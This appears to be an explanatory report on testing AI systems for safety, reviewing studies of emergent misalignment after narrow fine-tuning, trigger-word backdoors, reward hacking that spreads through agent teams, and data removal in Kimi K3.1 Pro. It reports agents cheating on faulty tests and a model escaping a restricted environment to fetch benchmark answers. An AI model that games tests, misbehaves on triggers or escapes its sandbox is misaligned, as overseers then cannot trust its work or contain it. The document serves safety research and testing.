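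To measure the effect, the researchers asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. The original GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and coherence, and incoherent answers were discarded. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, but the original never did. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time.

Several control experiments narrow down the cause:

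| Fine-tuning data | Similar misconduct on unrelated questions? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user didn't ask for | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for example to teach security | No |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | No |

The third row is the most informative because the code was the same and only the reason for writing it had changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers. In the last row, models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but didn't misbehave more widely, while the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so the effect isn't just a loss of safeguards.

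The effect doesn't require code either. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers. They then removed that instruction from the data and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences. The data often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and the model again gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, especially when a question was formatted like the training data. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been told to be evil had almost no such effect. Other groups have produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

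These rates come from a handful of selected questions, and Betley and colleagues caution that they may not predict how much harm a model would cause in practice. Most of the training data came from other language models. One group that trained on incorrect answers written by people also found broad misalignment, but it was strongly correlated with incoherence.

### A narrow trigger with a shared cause

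This effect complicates the INSYTE claim because, in these experiments, fine-tuning on a single type of task caused the surprising behaviour. Companies often fine-tune a general-purpose model for one job, which gives the resulting product a low score for functional breadth. By INSYTE's reasoning, such a product should be less likely to surprise its makers than a broader one.

The way the misconduct spreads supports the claim's reasoning, though. If a network handled programming and personal advice in separate parts, training it on bad code would not change its advice. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on tasks such as writing insecure code strengthened certain internal features, including a "toxic persona" feature that then became active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment and reduced the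 misconduct by suppressing that pattern. Because they intervened inside the model, their result is better evidence of shared structure than a correlation between test scores.

Good conduct can spread in the same way. In one study that Betley and colleagues cite, a little further training on harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment, even when the examples came from a single task in a different field.

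Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately or highly with those on unrelated test questions. The researchers also tried different training schedules to find one that would teach the narrow task without the wider misconduct, but none clearly improved conduct elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well.

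*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that models can learn to misbehave only on the training task, but that the general solution, misbehaving across tasks, is measurably more stable and efficient. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model has one internal setting for how much it cares about the user, and this setting affects all its answers. Training can make the model give bad medical advice just by lowering the setting. For the model to give bad advice only about medicine, it must also learn when to apply the change. If the training data contains only medical questions, nothing in it rewards learning that condition.

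This is close to the second premise of the INSYTE argument, except that here the shared structure spreads bad behaviour to new tasks. Shared structure can therefore make a system more capable and also make a fault in one function harder to contain. In the city-map experiment, however, a model that learned about new cities from questions about distance couldn't use that knowledge in its other tasks. The two results come from very different models, but together they suggest that engineers can't assume that a useful update will spread to other tasks or that a harmful one won't.

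Nobody has shown that wider task coverage makes emergent misalignment more likely. Betley and colleagues found that it was nearly absent in weaker models such as GPT-3.5, and another group found that the rate rose with size in most model families. But larger models usually also train on more varied data, so these results can't separate the effect of breadth from that of size. A direct test would pretrain models of the same size on narrower and wider collections of text, fine-tune them all on the same insecure code, and ask them questions on subjects that every collection covered. If the models trained on wider collections misbehaved more, that would be evidence for an effect of breadth.

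Emergent misalignment fits some senses of "emergent" better than others. It is untrained behaviour, and it was hard to predict; *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in an earlier survey failed to foresee it. It is less clearly an effect of scale, because researchers have found it in chat models with only half a billion parameters. It also doesn't depend on companies' safety training, since Betley and colleagues found it in a model that had only been pretrained. However, that model answered everything in code, which made it harder to tell bad conduct from bad code.

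### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking is earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks during training later cheated on unrelated ones. This spread resembles emergent misalignment, and Betley and colleagues cite a case in which training on reward hacking led to wider misconduct.

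Vaid's own experiments show that cheating can also spread with no training at all. They involved about 20,000 agents, each a separate session of a language model. Every agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. Some agents worked alone, and others could read a record of their teammates' work. The results for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, come from several experiments:

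| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always after an AI reviewer had rejected it | 34% |

A tendency that is rare in a single agent can become common in a team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one will cheat. If the system accepts that cheat and the other agents see it, most of them are likely to cheat too.

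Agents responded to the system's approval as well as to other agents' example. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen no one else do it. In a comparison group that wasn't told this, 4 of 68 cheated. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating considerably, but most agents still cheated if the system had already accepted a teammate's cheat. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

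Vaid concludes that cheating generalises to new tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on one problem, but on another all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Every task was a programming problem, so the experiments didn't test whether cheating generalises to other types of task.

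These experiments provide little evidence about whether broad training leads to general principles, because the models' weights never changed. They are more relevant to the other reason for expecting surprises from broad systems, which is that a system's functions and surroundings interact. An agent that can read its teammates' work can be influenced by it, and tests of an isolated agent miss this influence. Such tests would have put the agent's rate of cheating at 7%, which would have predicted its conduct in a team poorly.

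### Removing material from training

If an ability comes from wide task coverage, removing the tasks most closely related to it shouldn't remove it completely. The Chinese AI company Moonshot provided a rare test of this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi website describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains.

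As post-training increased, Moonshot found that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Because anyone can download the finished model, Moonshot removed both before release, while keeping general programming tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, on its own test of exploiting real flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

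| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material removed | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material kept | 90.5% |

The new model improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points with the security material and by 47.7 points without it, about five sixths as much. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the material that Moonshot removed. This supports the idea that training on other tasks, probably mainly programming, can produce a skill that nobody was trying to teach.

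The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which is a larger effect than the fall in its success rate from 90.5% to 81% suggests. But Moonshot built both versions on K3, whose pretraining came before the cuts, so the released model could still draw on whatever K3 had already learned about security. The filter may also have missed some material, and the remaining training tasks included ordinary debugging, which is closely related to finding flaws in a program. To measure the effect of coverage more cleanly, Moonshot would have to filter the pretraining data as well, and compare the result with a model that had lost the same amount of unrelated data.

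Removing training material may work better for facts than for skills made up of several parts. A model can't work out a hospital's telephone number if the number never appears in training. Exploiting a software flaw combines reading code, noticing mistakes, writing programs and trying again after a failure, all of which a model can learn from ordinary programming. Gandhi and colleagues' terminal agents fit this distinction, since many of their failures came in specialised fields where they lacked the necessary knowledge. But this is only a hypothesis. Many dangerous abilities need both facts and skills, and a system with a search tool can look up facts that its developers removed from training.

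Moonshot's test also measures only how well the model can hack when asked. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A model with weaker hacking skills could still be just as inclined to cheat.

### Testing a product with a low breadth score

Safety testers need to know a system's task coverage as well as its functional breadth, because each suggests different things to test:

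| System | Functional breadth | Task coverage | What to test, beyond normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcriber trained only on speech | Low | Narrow | Unusual speakers and recordings |
| Solar-farm robot | Medium | Narrow | Interference between its functions |
| CLARA 2 | Low | Wide | Requests outside its job, and its conduct after fine-tuning |
| CLARA 4 | High | Wide | All of the above, and its use of tools |

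No INSYTE score measures task coverage. The closest is underspecification, which measures how far a system works without explicit instructions. A system scores 0 if engineers wrote all its rules, 3 if it learned most of them from labelled data, and 4 if it learned from mostly unlabelled data. Because the score depends on how a system learned, a network trained only on unlabelled recordings of speech could score 4, as could a language model trained on much of the web.

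The people scoring a product may not know its task coverage either. Porter and colleagues say that scorers need to know what type of model a system uses, but that nobody should have to disclose proprietary information. Developers of large language models often keep their training data secret, so a hospital that buys an assistant may know only which model it runs on. Scorers would be safest assuming wide coverage for any product built on a general-purpose model. Users justify each score on the INSYTE worksheet, and they could record the underlying model and any later fine-tuning there.

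Fine-tuning is a good reason to repeat the tests, including those outside the product's job. Testers may need to use questions in the same format as the fine-tuning data, since some of Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models seemed well behaved until they had to answer in code. Rare misconduct also takes many trials to detect. If a system misbehaves in 1% of conversations, a tester who runs 300 independent conversations still has about a 5% chance of seeing no misconduct. Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when a certain word appeared in the request, and no number of trials without that word would have revealed the misalignment.

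Participants who evaluated INSYTE suggested using its scores in safety work to look for dangerous combinations, such as a rigidly programmed system in a fast-changing environment. One participant pointed out that an "administrative" tool in a hospital may seem low-risk but could be dangerous if it works with little supervision and influences clinical decisions. Others proposed using the scores to investigate accidents, train staff, or specify what kind of system an organisation is willing to accept. The radar chart suits these uses because a low score on one axis doesn't hide a high score on another.

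A participant from the car industry proposed using INSYTE to decide how thoroughly to test a system, much as car makers use safety integrity levels. This would be risky if regulators applied it to functional breadth alone. A medical assistant with one narrow job could then qualify for lighter testing, even though it ran on a model that had learned thousands of tasks and whose behaviour might change after fine-tuning on a single task. Regulators could prevent this by basing the amount of testing on functional breadth or task coverage, whichever is greater.
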